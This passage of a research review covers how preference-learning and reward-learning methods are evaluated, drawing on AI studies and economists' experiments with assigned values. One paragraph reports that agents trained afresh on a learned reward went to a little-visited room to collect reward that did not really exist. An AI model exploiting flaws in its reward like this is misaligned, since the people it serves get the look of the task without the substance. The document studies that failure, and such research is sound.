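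Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also simulated three robot tasks. Across 1,000 combinations of user and scene, the average correlation between alignment and the share of the best reward earned ranged from 0.41 to 0.45 across the tasks. The correlation between reward in a training scene and reward in a test scene averaged 0.44 and 0.48 in two driving tasks, but 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. They used random weights as the "learned" ones, and many of these were far from the truth, so the figures may not hold for a comparison between good learners. Still, a study should report one score of each kind and compute the behaviour score on several maps that the learner did not train on.

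### Training a new agent on the learned reward

In many experiments, an agent trains on a reward that is updated as people compare clips of the agent's behavior. Researchers then score that same agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a new agent trains from scratch on the final reward, which is kept fixed.

With the methods of the time, the new agent often failed. In a simulated running task with answers generated from the true reward, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of questions improved its performance but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the questions came to be mostly about good running, so the learned reward gave little guidance to a beginner that still ran badly.

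In a smaller task, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so the learned reward there was close to arbitrary, and new agents sometimes went there to collect reward that didn't exist. Averaging five separately trained rewards fixed this in the small task. Gleave and colleagues had seen a similar failure in 2020 with rewards learned from demonstrations.

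A good score for the original agent shows that the whole procedure produced good behaviour, which may be all a developer needs. To test whether the learner recovered what the person wanted, researchers should train several new agents, because a single one may fail through bad luck in training.

### A score that needs no true reward

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a score that compares a reward function with a person's choices. It counts the pairs of trajectories that the reward ranks as the person did (P) and the pairs that it ranks the other way (Q):

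$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only for the person. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one, so a reward that agrees with 90 percent of choices scores 0.8. The coefficient therefore has all the weaknesses of accuracy on held-back choices, including that it gives credit for copying the person's biases.

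The paper's human study tested whether the coefficient helps people write rewards by hand. Eleven specialists adjusted eight weights for a simulated moon lander, trying to match an expert's preferences between clips. Everyone saw the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Landers trained on the final weights reached the pad 63 percent of the time for specialists who saw the coefficient and 20 percent for those who didn't (p = 0.042).

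The score is more informative when researchers assign the preferences, because they can compute it against both the participants' choices and the true ranking of the same pairs. A learner that agrees more with the choices than with the true ranking has probably learned the participants' errors.

### What a guess would score

A learner can score well on all of these measures while ignoring the participant. If the assigned aim is common sense, a learner with good background knowledge can guess it.

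In the *CRED* study's navigation task, a learner that asks no questions and assumes every feature is equally bad would have a correlation of 0.67 with the true reward, if the features are uncorrelated and equally spread. A guess that only asphalt matters would score 0.91, well above the median of 0.78 that CRED reached with people's answers. In the tabletop task, a guess that only electronics matter would score 0.89, while CRED reached 0.97.

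This doesn't undermine the comparison between CRED and the two methods it was compared with, because all three started without favoring any weights. It would matter if someone added a learner built on a language model. That learner could score best because it started with a bias toward delivery robots avoiding roads, and a reader would conclude that it was better at learning from people.

Language models make such guesses well. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model to estimate people's trade-offs in seven datasets of choices, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. Before seeing any of a person's choices, a learner given these estimates was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than one that started with no information. On most of the datasets, describing only the task to the model helped almost as much as describing both the task and the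 person.

How well a language model can guess a reward depends on the aim. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had a language model write rewards from a description of the task, with or without a description of the aim, and compared the resulting rankings with those of the true reward. In a traffic task that aimed to maximise average speed, the coefficient was 0.67 with no description of the aim, 0.94 with a realistic one and 1.00 with a very detailed one. In a diabetes task that aimed to reduce health risks, it was 0.16 with no description and only 0.21 with the very detailed one. These figures are averages of three runs, and some vary widely between runs, but they show that researchers need to check how good the guess is for their own task.

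One remedy is to assign arbitrary preferences, like the random weights that Lin and colleagues gave customers in their flight-booking game. Each pair of players played with six different sets of weights, so no single guess can do well on all of them.

Giving people different aims helps only if some people want more of a feature and others want less of it. Suppose half the participants in the navigation task have the original weights and the other half have the weights on grass and asphalt swapped. A guess that both surfaces are equally bad has a cosine of 0.90 with either set of weights. If researchers instead reverse every weight for half the participants, any fixed guess has an average cosine of zero. Reversing the weight on length would make the robot wander forever, so this works only for features that a person could sensibly want more or less of. Strange aims also make it more important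 to check that participants understand them.

The most general remedy is to run the learner without human input, giving it the same task description and background knowledge but no answers. Researchers can then report how far people's answers move the score from that baseline towards a perfect one. If participants have different aims, researchers can also give the learner one person's answers and score it against another person's aim, which should produce a much worse score if the learner is using the answers.

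### Separating human error from learner error

A poor score may come from the participants' answers or from the learner. To find out which, researchers can have a program answer each participant's questions perfectly from the true reward, train the same learner on those answers, and compare the scores. They should keep the questions fixed because many learners choose each question based on the previous answer, so the program's answers could otherwise soon lead to different questions.

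Adding a few more runs gives a more detailed diagnosis. The scores here are invented:

| Answers the learner receives | Score | Likely reason for the drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers to a very large set of questions | 0.98 | |
| Perfect answers to the participants' questions | 0.90 | Too few questions, or uninformative ones |
| The same, with random errors at the participants' rate | 0.84 | Inconsistent answers |
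| The participants' own answers | 0.75 | Misunderstanding, or a wrong preference model |
| None | 0.67 | Loss of everything the answers contributed |

In this example, better questions and clearer instructions would each help about as much as making the learner better at handling random errors. The last row shows that people's answers raised the learner's score only 0.08 above what it could have got by guessing.

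Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made the central comparison for a simulated walker. In the first round of questions, a crowd and a program judged the same pairs of clips, with 50 people voting on each pair. Their normalised return is the return of the agent trained on the learned reward, divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward:

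| Task | Crowd's answers | Program's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walking | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Running | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The crowd did better, although its answers matched the "perfect" ones only 58 to 75 percent of the time. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. The clips at this stage mostly showed aimless movement, and people often said neither was better, while the program always picked a winner based on tiny differences in reward. Perfect answers are therefore not always the most useful. A learner that assumes the logistic rule may do better with answers that follow it, errors included, so researchers should try both kinds of program.

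By the end of training, the program was ahead on standing, 0.96 to 0.61. This gap is harder to interpret because the program and the crowd labeled different clips after the first round. The crowd also worked from a verbal description, while the score used a reward function that nobody in the crowd had seen. The "walking" agent that people trained was running, which suggests that some of the gap came from the description.

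### What 12 to 50 people can show

Many human studies of preference learners have between 12 and 50 participants. For each study size, the table gives the smallest difference between two learners that the study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting at the usual 5 percent significance level. The middle column is in standard deviations of the difference between a person's two scores, and the last column is in standard deviations of scores across people.

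| Participants | Everyone tries both learners | Half try each learner |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across people, a study that splits 12 participants into two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.27, but will usually miss one of 0.15. Having everyone try both learners is much more efficient, as long as the order varies and people's experience with the first learner doesn't affect how they respond to the second. Asking each person more questions makes that person's score more precise, but it doesn't make 12 people more representative.

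The moon-lander result is fragile because the comparison was small. The group without the coefficient had five people, with an average success rate of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, as would happen if one person's lander always succeeded and the other four never did. The test was also one-sided, so it looked only for an improvement. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.08. The coefficient may well help, but one more success in the smaller group could have erased the result.

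Small studies are especially weak evidence that a learner is safe for everyone. A learner that works for all 12 participants could still fail for up to 22 percent of people, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 50 successes out of 50, the limit is 6 percent. A dozen people are enough to reveal a large difference between two learners or a common misunderstanding, and 50 can reveal a moderate difference, but neither sample provides much evidence about unusual people whose preferences the learner gets badly wrong.

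## How economists test measuring methods on values they assigned

A preference learner's score depends on how well people answered and how the algorithm used their answers. Economists often have to judge only the answers. For example, a government can't look up the price of a cleaner lake, so it asks people living nearby what it would be worth to them. Economists call this contingent valuation and use it in cost-benefit studies and in lawsuits over environmental damage. Checking the answers is as hard as checking whether a robot has learned what its owner wants.

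Economists first assign each participant a value, run the measuring method as if nobody knew that value, and check whether the method recovers it. If it does, they use the method to measure homegrown values. The BDM method failed the assigned-value test in Cason and Plott's $2 card experiment.

### Two auctions that should give the same answer

The BDM method also works for buying. A participant names the most she would pay, and buys at the random price if it is no higher than her bid. In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under both rules, a buyer's own bid doesn't set the price she pays, so her best bid is what the item is worth to her.

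Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2002), in *Revealing Consumers' Willingness-To-Pay*, compared the two rules with a sample of French consumers. They measured how far bids were from valuations on average and how widely the bids were scattered. The Vickrey auction did better overall, at least with the training they gave participants.

The rules may differ in practice because they punish mistakes differently. Suppose the random price can be anything from $0 to $10, and an auction has four rivals whose values are spread evenly over the same range and who bid truthfully. A participant who bids $2 too much loses this amount on average:

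| Value of the good to her | BDM method | Vickrey auction |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20 cents | 3 cents |
| $5 | 20 cents | 21 cents |
| $8 | 20 cents | 66 cents |

Overbidding hurts a bidder only when the price falls between the good's value to her and her bid. The price is the highest of four rival bids, which is usually high, so people with high values have a strong reason to bid carefully and people with low values have almost none. Which rule looks better can therefore depend on the values the experimenter assigns, and a fair test should cover the range expected in real use.

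### Survey questions about a public good

Vossler and McKee (2006), in *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*, tested the kinds of questions surveys ask about lakes and forests. They gave 264 students at the University of Tennessee $10 each and a card stating what a good was worth to them. The good was money that everyone in the group would receive if a majority voted for it. About half the students had an exact value between $1.50 and $9.50, and the rest had a $2 range.

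Each student voted on four proposals, each with a different question format, and a die roll then determined which proposal counted. In the paid groups, if that proposal passed, every student received the value on her card minus the cost. The researchers asked the unpaid groups to vote as if the money were real. A student whose card said $4.50 should vote yes at a cost of $3 and no at a cost of $5.

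| Question format | Students who made any error | Students who made an error of more than $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no at one cost | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| The same, then "how certain are you?" after a yes | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Circle the highest acceptable cost from $1 to $10 | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Yes or no at each of the ten costs | 44.7% | 18.7% |
| "Definitely yes" to "definitely no" at each cost (two versions) | 75.9%, 80.5% | 46.1%, 49.6% |

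Vossler and McKee conclude that the single yes-or-no vote works best. But much of its lead over the list of ten yes-or-no questions comes from the way they counted errors, since a student with ten questions has ten chances to make one. For each student, two of the ten costs were 50 cents from her value and the other eight were more than $1 away. In single votes, the error rates at those distances were 15.3 and 5.6 percent. If students answering the list had made independent errors at the same rates, 55 percent of them would have made at least one, which is more than the 44.7 percent who did. So the list seems to have been no less accurate per question.

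That explanation does not apply to the format that asked students to circle an amount, which required a single answer. In that format, 43 percent of the answers were off by more than a dollar. In discussions afterward, some students said they had thought they could make more money by understating what they would pay.

The questions about certainty matter for preference learners because many interfaces let raters say that one reply is "slightly" or "much" better. There is weak evidence (p = 0.096) that adding a certainty question increased errors in the vote itself. On one of the cards with five possible answers, more than half of the students who knew their exact value used at least one of the three uncertain answers. Some did so even when the cost was at least $2.50 from their value. They used these answers more often when the cost was close to their value, so the answers carried information.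 But people also tend to use whatever answers they are offered, so a learner that takes every "slightly better" literally will infer doubt where there is none.

Payment made no detectable difference to the error rate. In the single vote, about 9 percent of paid students and 8 percent of unpaid students made an error, and a sample of this size rules out a gap of more than about eight percentage points. Vossler and McKee also cite a 2001 experiment in which the error rates were 16.1 percent for real votes and 16.8 percent for hypothetical ones.

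This is surprising, because reviews of studies on homegrown values find that people tend to overstate what they would pay when no money will change hands. Vossler and McKee suggest that the difference lies in how people arrive at a value. Someone answering a survey about a lake has to form a value and then report it, but a value card supplies the value, so their experiment tests only the reporting. People may report a value honestly whether or not they will have to pay, yet form it less carefully, or more generously, when they won't. A question format can therefore work well with assigned values and still give wrong answers when people have to form their own.

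### Choosing between options with several attributes

Of the methods economists use, choice experiments most resemble a preference learner's questions. People choose between options described by several attributes, such as two plans for a lake that differ in water quality, public access and cost. The analyst then estimates how much each attribute is worth, usually with a version of the logistic rule.

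First-stage tests of choice experiments have produced conflicting results. *Incentive compatibility tests of choice experiment value elicitation questions* (Collins and Vossler, 2009) compared questions with two and three options, under several rules for deciding which option the group would get. Overall, few choices contradicted the assigned preferences, but there was a modest bias towards the status quo.

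Luchini and Watson (2014), in *Are choice experiments reliable?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with an experiment about imaginary tokens. Participants could buy a token and sell it back to the experimenter for the sum of its attribute values. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Choice under Oaths*, give the values:

| Attribute | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
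| Size | small £0.50 | medium £2.50 | large £4.00 |
| Colour | red £1.00 | yellow £1.50 | blue £2.00 |
| Shape | circle £1.50 | triangle £3.00 | square £6.00 |
| Cost | £2.00 | £3.00 | £4.00 |

Suppose token A is a large red triangle that costs £3, and token B is a small blue square that costs £2:

| | Resale value | Profit | Profit if she ignores shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 4.00 + 1.00 + 3.00 = £8.00 | £5.00 | £2.00 |
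| Token B | 0.50 + 2.00 + 6.00 = £8.50 | £6.50 | £0.50 |

The payoff-maximising choice is B, but someone who overlooks shape will choose A. In the experiment, participants could also decline both tokens.

Students at the University of Aberdeen answered nine such questions. The 47 students who received a flat £12 made the payoff-maximising choice 56.3 percent of the time. Another 54 students, who received £6 plus their profit or loss on one randomly selected question, did so 59.9 percent of the time, which is not a significant improvement. When Jacquemet and colleagues then added an on-screen calculator, the share was 61.6 percent for students whose pay didn't depend on their choices and 64.9 percent for those whose pay did, but about half of the students never opened the calculator.

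In *Moving beyond the contingent valuation versus choice experiment debate*, Lloyd-Smith, Zawojska and Adamowicz (2018) repeated the paid version at the University of Alberta and got a very different result from the figures above, which suggest that choice experiments can't even recover the value of a token. They used the same software and almost the same instructions, with Canadian dollars in place of pounds. The 58 participants who saw the original table made the best choice 86.6 percent of the time, and the 57 who read the same information as ordinary sentences did so 87.3 percent of the time.

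The pattern of the Aberdeen scores may help explain the gap. Among the unpaid students, 45 percent got exactly six of the nine questions right, and nobody got more than seven. If errors had been independent, only about 22 percent would have scored six. The Aberdeen and Alberta results also differed most on three of the questions. Many Aberdeen students therefore probably got the same few questions wrong, perhaps because they shared a misunderstanding or a shortcut. Whatever the cause, one laboratory's result would have been a poor basis for accepting or rejecting the method.

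Jacquemet and colleagues' main finding was that 78.3 percent of choices were payoff-maximising when unpaid Aberdeen students signed an oath to tell the truth. Oaths to do the task or one's duty conscientiously helped much less (63.7 and 61.6 percent). The researchers recommend truth-telling oaths for real surveys. But participants in Alberta did better without any oath, so the oath may mainly have fixed whatever went wrong in Aberdeen.

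The format seemed to matter on the first question, where about 86 percent of participants who saw a table made the best choice, compared with 73 percent of those who read sentences. That difference was only borderline significant, and it disappeared over all nine questions. A study that asks each person only a few questions can't count on participants learning as they go.

### What happens when some people ignore an attribute

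A low share of correct choices doesn't show how wrong the estimated values will be. Suppose the analyst uses pairs of tokens that differ in one attribute, and people follow the logistic rule with β = 1 for amounts in pounds. Everyone pays attention to cost, but 30 percent ignore shape and guess whenever only the shapes differ. The analyst fits one set of values to everybody's choices:

| | Assigned difference | Estimated difference |
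|---|---|---|
| Triangle instead of circle | £1.50 | £0.96 |
| Square instead of circle | £4.50 | £1.68 |

The second estimate is much lower than £3.15, which is 70 percent of £4.50, because the 30 percent who guess will pick the circle half the time. This means at most 85 percent of choices can favour the square, however much everyone else values it. The logistic rule converts 85 percent to a difference of £1.73, so the estimate can't be higher than that.

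These participants are harder to detect than people who guess at everything, because they answer questions about cost, size and colour as well as anyone else. With assigned values, the researcher can see that their errors all involve shape. With homegrown values, the researcher can't distinguish someone who overlooks shape from someone who doesn't care about it, for whom a value of zero would be correct. The first stage can at least show how often people overlook an attribute in a given display. If 30 percent miss it when it is worth up to £4.50 to them, the researcher should redesign the display before asking anyone about their own preferences.

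### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

The tests described so far compare question formats. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) kept the question the same and varied what people knew about the payment rule. They used the binarized scoring rule, which pays people for reporting how likely they think an event is. The payment is a chance to win a prize, as with the lottery tickets described earlier, so in theory people do best by reporting honestly, however cautious they are about money.

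The experimenters selected a red or a blue urn at random and told each participant the chance that it was red, such as 8 in 10. They then asked her for that chance. She only had to repeat the number. If she reported a probability q, her chance of winning $8 was 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. When the true chance of red is 80 percent, her options include:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
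|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The truth gives the best overall chance, and the researchers told everyone so. They then gave different groups of about 60 students different amounts of further detail:

| Further detail about the payment rule | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
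|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A short description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The exact chances, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Showing people the exact incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Another group began without this information but saw after each round what their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

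When people in the group with the exact chances misreported, they tended to move towards 50 percent. The table of options shows why this is tempting. Changing a report from 80 to 70 percent lowers the chance of winning $8 by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely, the change lowers the overall chance by one point, which is worth 8 cents. Each report had only a 1 in 15 chance of counting, so the average cost was about half a cent. False reports were still common with the calculator, but they were about as likely to move away from 50 percent as towards it. This suggests that the pull towards the centre came partly from trouble combining the two chances.

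Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in a *Replication Report* and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Their work supports the original analysis but does not add a new experiment. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared methods online in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* and likewise found that payment rules with better theoretical properties did not always produce better data than simply asking people.

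This problem is less of a risk in a study that pays for comparisons between two clips, because participants have no middle answer to hedge with. The risk returns if they report how strongly they prefer a clip or how likely they are to choose it. A reasonable approach is to tell participants truthfully that honest answers pay best, describe the procedure briefly, and offer the full details on request. Only one person in the group that received no further detail asked for it. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about withholding information about incentives, and the results from the group with the short description suggest that doing so isn't necessary.

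### Moving to values nobody assigned

Danz and colleagues also carried out the second stage by repeating a well-known 2007 study on gender and competition, in which people solve addition problems, choose whether to compete in a tournament, and say how they think they ranked. The researchers again gave only some participants the exact chances of winning for each report. Among participants who didn't get this information, men rated their chance of ranking first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did, which is consistent with the original study. The gap was 4 points and not statistically significant among those who did get it.

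Nobody knows what these students believed, so the second stage alone can't show which group's reports were more accurate. The evidence for trusting the first group comes from the urns, where the right answer was known and the exact chances moved people's reports towards the centre. The second stage is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because the two groups had only 74 and 68 people, and a difference as large as the one between 15 and 4 points would arise by chance about one time in six.

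The second stage can also uncover conditions that tests with value cards miss. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) report a field experiment on people's own values for a public good, with decisions that ranged from financially binding to having no direct financial consequences. They conclude that surveys can produce truthful answers if people think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. For a preference learner, the equivalent condition might be that the shopkeeper believes her taps will change the robot's routes.

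### What a preference-learning study can borrow

The most useful practice to borrow from economists is testing the questions separately from the inference. Before training any learner, researchers can give people an assigned reward function, ask for comparisons, ratings or written descriptions, and score the answers against it. If 40 percent of the answers are wrong, trying other algorithms won't explain why, and the researchers would do better to change the question and test it again.

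A method that fails on simple known values needs a specific reason to be trusted on harder ones. Sometimes the reason is that the simple test requires arithmetic, since a person who is bad at adding up token prices may have no trouble choosing between two apartments. Jacquemet and colleagues reply that the method is most needed where no real choices exist to check it against, and that even real choices may not be people's best ones. That is a good argument for running the simple test, but it doesn't show that a failure caused by arithmetic would also occur with apartments. Researchers who blame the arithmetic should test whether it caused the failure, for example by giving people the same assigned values in a form that requires no adding.

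Other parts of the economists' approach don't transfer as easily. Economists usually assign one number per good, so a student with a $4.50 card who votes yes at $5 has made a mistake under any theory of how people choose. A reward function covers many features over a sequence of steps, so the right answer can depend on whether people judge a clip by its total reward or by its regret, as the van study showed. Choice experiments come closer because a token's value is the sum of its features' values, but a token doesn't involve a sequence of steps.

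Economists also often need only the distribution of values in a group. Two of Vossler and McKee's formats produced many individual errors but got this distribution about right, because answers that were too high and too low cancelled out. That is enough for deciding whether to clean up a lake, but a robot that works for one shopkeeper needs to know her values in particular, and other people's errors don't cancel out hers.

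These differences suggest adding steps between the two stages. Researchers could assign weights of −1 for a minute and −3 for a crossing, and first describe each route only by its minutes and crossings. Next, they could show the same pairs of routes on a map, with the minutes and crossings still visible. Finally, they could use the map with shopkeepers' own preferences. If people make few errors with the numbers but favor the straighter line once they see the map, the map is causing the bias, and researchers can correct it before it affects what a learner infers about shopkeepers' preferences.

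## What assigned preferences leave out

A participant who has learned that a crossing is as bad as three extra minutes knows this before she sees the first map, whereas the shopkeeper may have to work out how much she minds crossings while she taps. Assigning preferences can reduce a study's ecological validity, which is how closely behaviour in the study matches behaviour in the setting it stands for, in several ways. Most of them probably make a learner look better than it would in the shop, but a few make it look worse.

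### Preferences that people discover, feel and change

Suppose the shopkeeper treats a crossing as being as bad as one extra minute during her first 10 comparisons, then realises that it bothers her more and treats it as being as bad as three extra minutes in the next 30 comparisons. In each comparison, she can avoid a crossing by taking a route that is two minutes longer. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, she avoids it 27 percent of the time at first and 73 percent later, or 62 percent overall. A learner that fits one fixed preference to all 40 comparisons estimates that a crossing is worth 2.5 minutes. The same learner would correctly estimate three minutes for a participant assigned that preference from the start, so assigning preferences inflates its score.

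Assigning preferences can also hide a real advantage of a learner's questions. Questions that compare two routes feature by feature may help the shopkeeper notice how much crossings worry her, but a participant given a table of values has no such worry to notice. There is good evidence, described earlier, that people construct some preferences as they answer. That evidence concerns people's answers, not learners' scores, so it doesn't show how large either bias is.

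Assigned objectives are usually given in words, so participants can easily repeat them to the learner. In Ellis and Huang's study, participants followed their own taste, and their choices predicted their preferences better than their written prompts did. If the researchers had instead told everyone to take the lottery with the highest average value, participants could have copied that instruction into their prompts, and the prompts might have been the better predictor. Assigned preferences therefore favour learners that read descriptions. Teaching the objective through examples or a picture, like the blueprint in the Minecraft study, should reduce this bias.

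Assigned preferences also leave out people's feelings about what they want. If Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had run only their token markets and not their mug markets, they would have concluded that owning something doesn't affect the price people put on it. A learner that relies on choices may have a preference model that lacks such feelings, so assigning preferences probably makes it look better than it would with people's own preferences. Assignment may make a learner that reads faces look worse, because someone watching her own van hit a parked car should react more strongly than a viewer who loses $5 in poker chips. The taxi study had no group with larger or more personal losses, so it doesn't test this.

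An assigned objective also stays the same until the session ends, whereas people's own preferences can change, as some seem to have done in the kidney studies. A learner that treats old and new answers equally loses nothing in a study with a fixed objective, but it could do badly over a year in the shop. Researchers can test for this by changing the assigned weights halfway through without telling the learner. A sudden change is easier to detect than a gradual one, so a learner that misses it will probably miss real changes too.

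Finally, people care about things that nobody listed. Suppose the shopkeeper dislikes dark alleys as much as one extra minute, and most of the quiet detours on her map go through an alley. She will accept an alley and up to two extra minutes to avoid a crossing. A learner that models only minutes and crossings will estimate that a crossing is as bad as two extra minutes. If a well-lit detour adds two and a half minutes, the robot will cross the busy road, although she would have preferred the detour.

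In a study with assigned preferences, the researcher usually gives the learner the same features that determine the true preferences. The learner then lacks a relevant feature only if participants bring in preferences of their own, as volunteers did in the *Residual Reward Models* study when they marked down clumsy-looking clips. Researchers can test how a learner handles a missing feature by assigning preferences over three features and giving the learner only two.

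### When an assigned preference is harder to hold

The shopkeeper doesn't have to memorise that she hates crossings. But many participants in the van study failed the survey about its rules, and the students in Aberdeen often chose the wrong token. Assigning preferences causes mistakes like these, so a learner that does poorly on such answers might do better with people who know what they want.

People may follow assigned preferences less reliably than their own, and the difference could be large. Suppose their answers match their own preferences 90 percent of the time, but match a memorised table only 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote over repeated answers needs roughly three times as many answers to be equally reliable when people answer from the table.

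It is hard to say in general which bias is stronger. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion study, people's first choices disagreed with assigned values somewhat less often than with their own survey answers. But some of the disagreement with survey answers comes from errors in the survey, so the result doesn't show that assigned values are easier to act on. An evaluation probably overstates how well a learner will do if participants are given a simple objective that stays on the screen, and may understate it if they have to memorise a long table.

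### People who know they are training an AI

All of this assumes that people express a preference the same way whatever they think their answers are for. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this assumption with the ultimatum game. Participants recruited on Prolific played 24 rounds. In each round, a partner proposed how to split $10, offering the participant between $1 and $6. If the participant rejected the offer, neither side got anything. The researchers told one group that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. The control group played the same game without hearing about any training.

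The 110 people in the training group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the 103 people in the control group (p = 0.01). The two groups accepted higher offers about equally often. The reported test statistic implies a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations for the low offers.

The training group might have rejected low offers only to get a more generous opponent next time. To test this, a second experiment added a group training an AI that only other participants would face. This group rejected low offers as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

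Fairness cost participants very little money in these experiments. They received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was drawn, and about 0.6 cents on average. The researchers suggest that people might behave differently with more money at stake.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments. The researchers also invited participants back and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one the first time still rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

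Why people change their behavior when training AI is less clear. The researchers didn't ask the roughly 200 to 300 participants in each experiment about their motives, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Kool suggests that the participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

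A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tried to separate these explanations. In this study, the AI would learn how to respond to proposals instead of how to make them. Participants who accepted unfair offers would earn more immediately and teach the AI to accept stingy proposals later. Across three experiments, people training the AI still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation. The rejections rule out a calculated attempt to earn more, but participants who had thought it over and wanted a fair AI would have rejected the offers too.

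Payment is supposed to make participants prefer more money, but people who thought they were training an AI departed further from that preference. If researchers score a learner against the payoffs, they will count a participant's deliberate lesson in fairness as a mistake. Larger payments may help, as may tasks in which nobody has a reason to teach the AI anything except the assigned goal.

When participants are assigned an objective, knowing that their answers will train a robot can help, because a participant who wants the robot to learn the goal has a reason to answer carefully. This knowledge becomes a problem if she thinks the goal is bad for a robot or has her own theory of how to teach. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn from their choices. A preference-learning study probably should explain this in a sentence or two, since the people who trained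 Atari agents did harm by rewarding steps they thought would help.

The problem is hardest to avoid with people's own preferences. If a learner trains on the choices people make as teachers but is scored against the choices they make for themselves, it will lose points for correctly learning what it was taught. Those private choices are not always the right standard. The shopkeeper may dash across a busy road herself and still want her robot to go around. Her private choices are the ground truth if the aim is to predict her own behaviour, but what she wants the robot to do matters more if it acts on her behalf. Researchers who need both kinds of choices should collect the private ones before mentioning any training, since the change in behaviour persisted after the training had ended.

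*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites this work, along with evidence that raters interpret the same principles differently, and concludes that human judgements are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. That seems right, and it applies to the preferences assigned as ground truth as much as to the data the learner is given.

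### Whether laboratory behaviour carries over

Economists have long argued about whether people behave the same way outside the laboratory. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, describe a person's utility as the sum of two parts:

$$U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)$$

In Levitt and List's model, W is the effect of an action *a* on a person's wealth when the stakes are *v*. M is the action's moral cost or benefit, which also depends on the social norm against it, *n*, and on how closely others are watching, *s*. Laboratories tend to have close scrutiny and low stakes, so the model predicts that people will behave better there than elsewhere. Levitt and List add two influences: the context participants bring with them and the kind of person who volunteers.

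List ran experiments with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, even though nothing obliged them to. At a card show, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was recording them, higher offers brought little improvement in quality unless the buyer could have the card graded and might also come back. Another study compared people's donations in the laboratory with their records of giving. Those who had never given to the charities before gave them 60 percent of their money in the experiment.

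Small details of an experiment can also have large effects on what people choose. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which people could give money to a stranger. When the screen showed a pair of eyes, 88 percent gave something, compared with 55 percent without the eyes. The webcam icon in Treiman and colleagues' 2023 experiments may have had a similar effect. Only the training groups saw it, so some of their extra rejections could have come from feeling watched. In other experiments, people cooperated at very different rates depending on whether the researchers called the same game "Community" or "Wall Street". People might likewise show a stronger dislike of crossings in a study named "Safe Streets" than in one named "Fast Delivery".

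In the model, if a choice has no moral side, M drops out and only the payoff matters. Comparing a 12-minute route with an 8-minute one has little to do with morality, so most of Levitt and List's evidence is a weak objection to a study of delivery routes. It applies much more to studies in which raters judge chatbot answers about politics or decide which patient should receive a kidney. Scrutiny may still make participants in a route study more careful than a tired shopkeeper would be.

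Smith had already given the opposing view in 1980. His principle of parallelism holds that what researchers establish in the laboratory also applies elsewhere under similar conditions. He asked anyone who calls an experiment unrealistic whether the theory under test includes the feature the experiment lacks, and whether any evidence from outside the laboratory shows that this feature changes behaviour. He argued that an experiment needs to be relevant to its purpose but doesn't have to resemble daily life. Physicists tested whether gravity bends light by observing stars during a solar eclipse, and the rarity of eclipses was no objection to the test.

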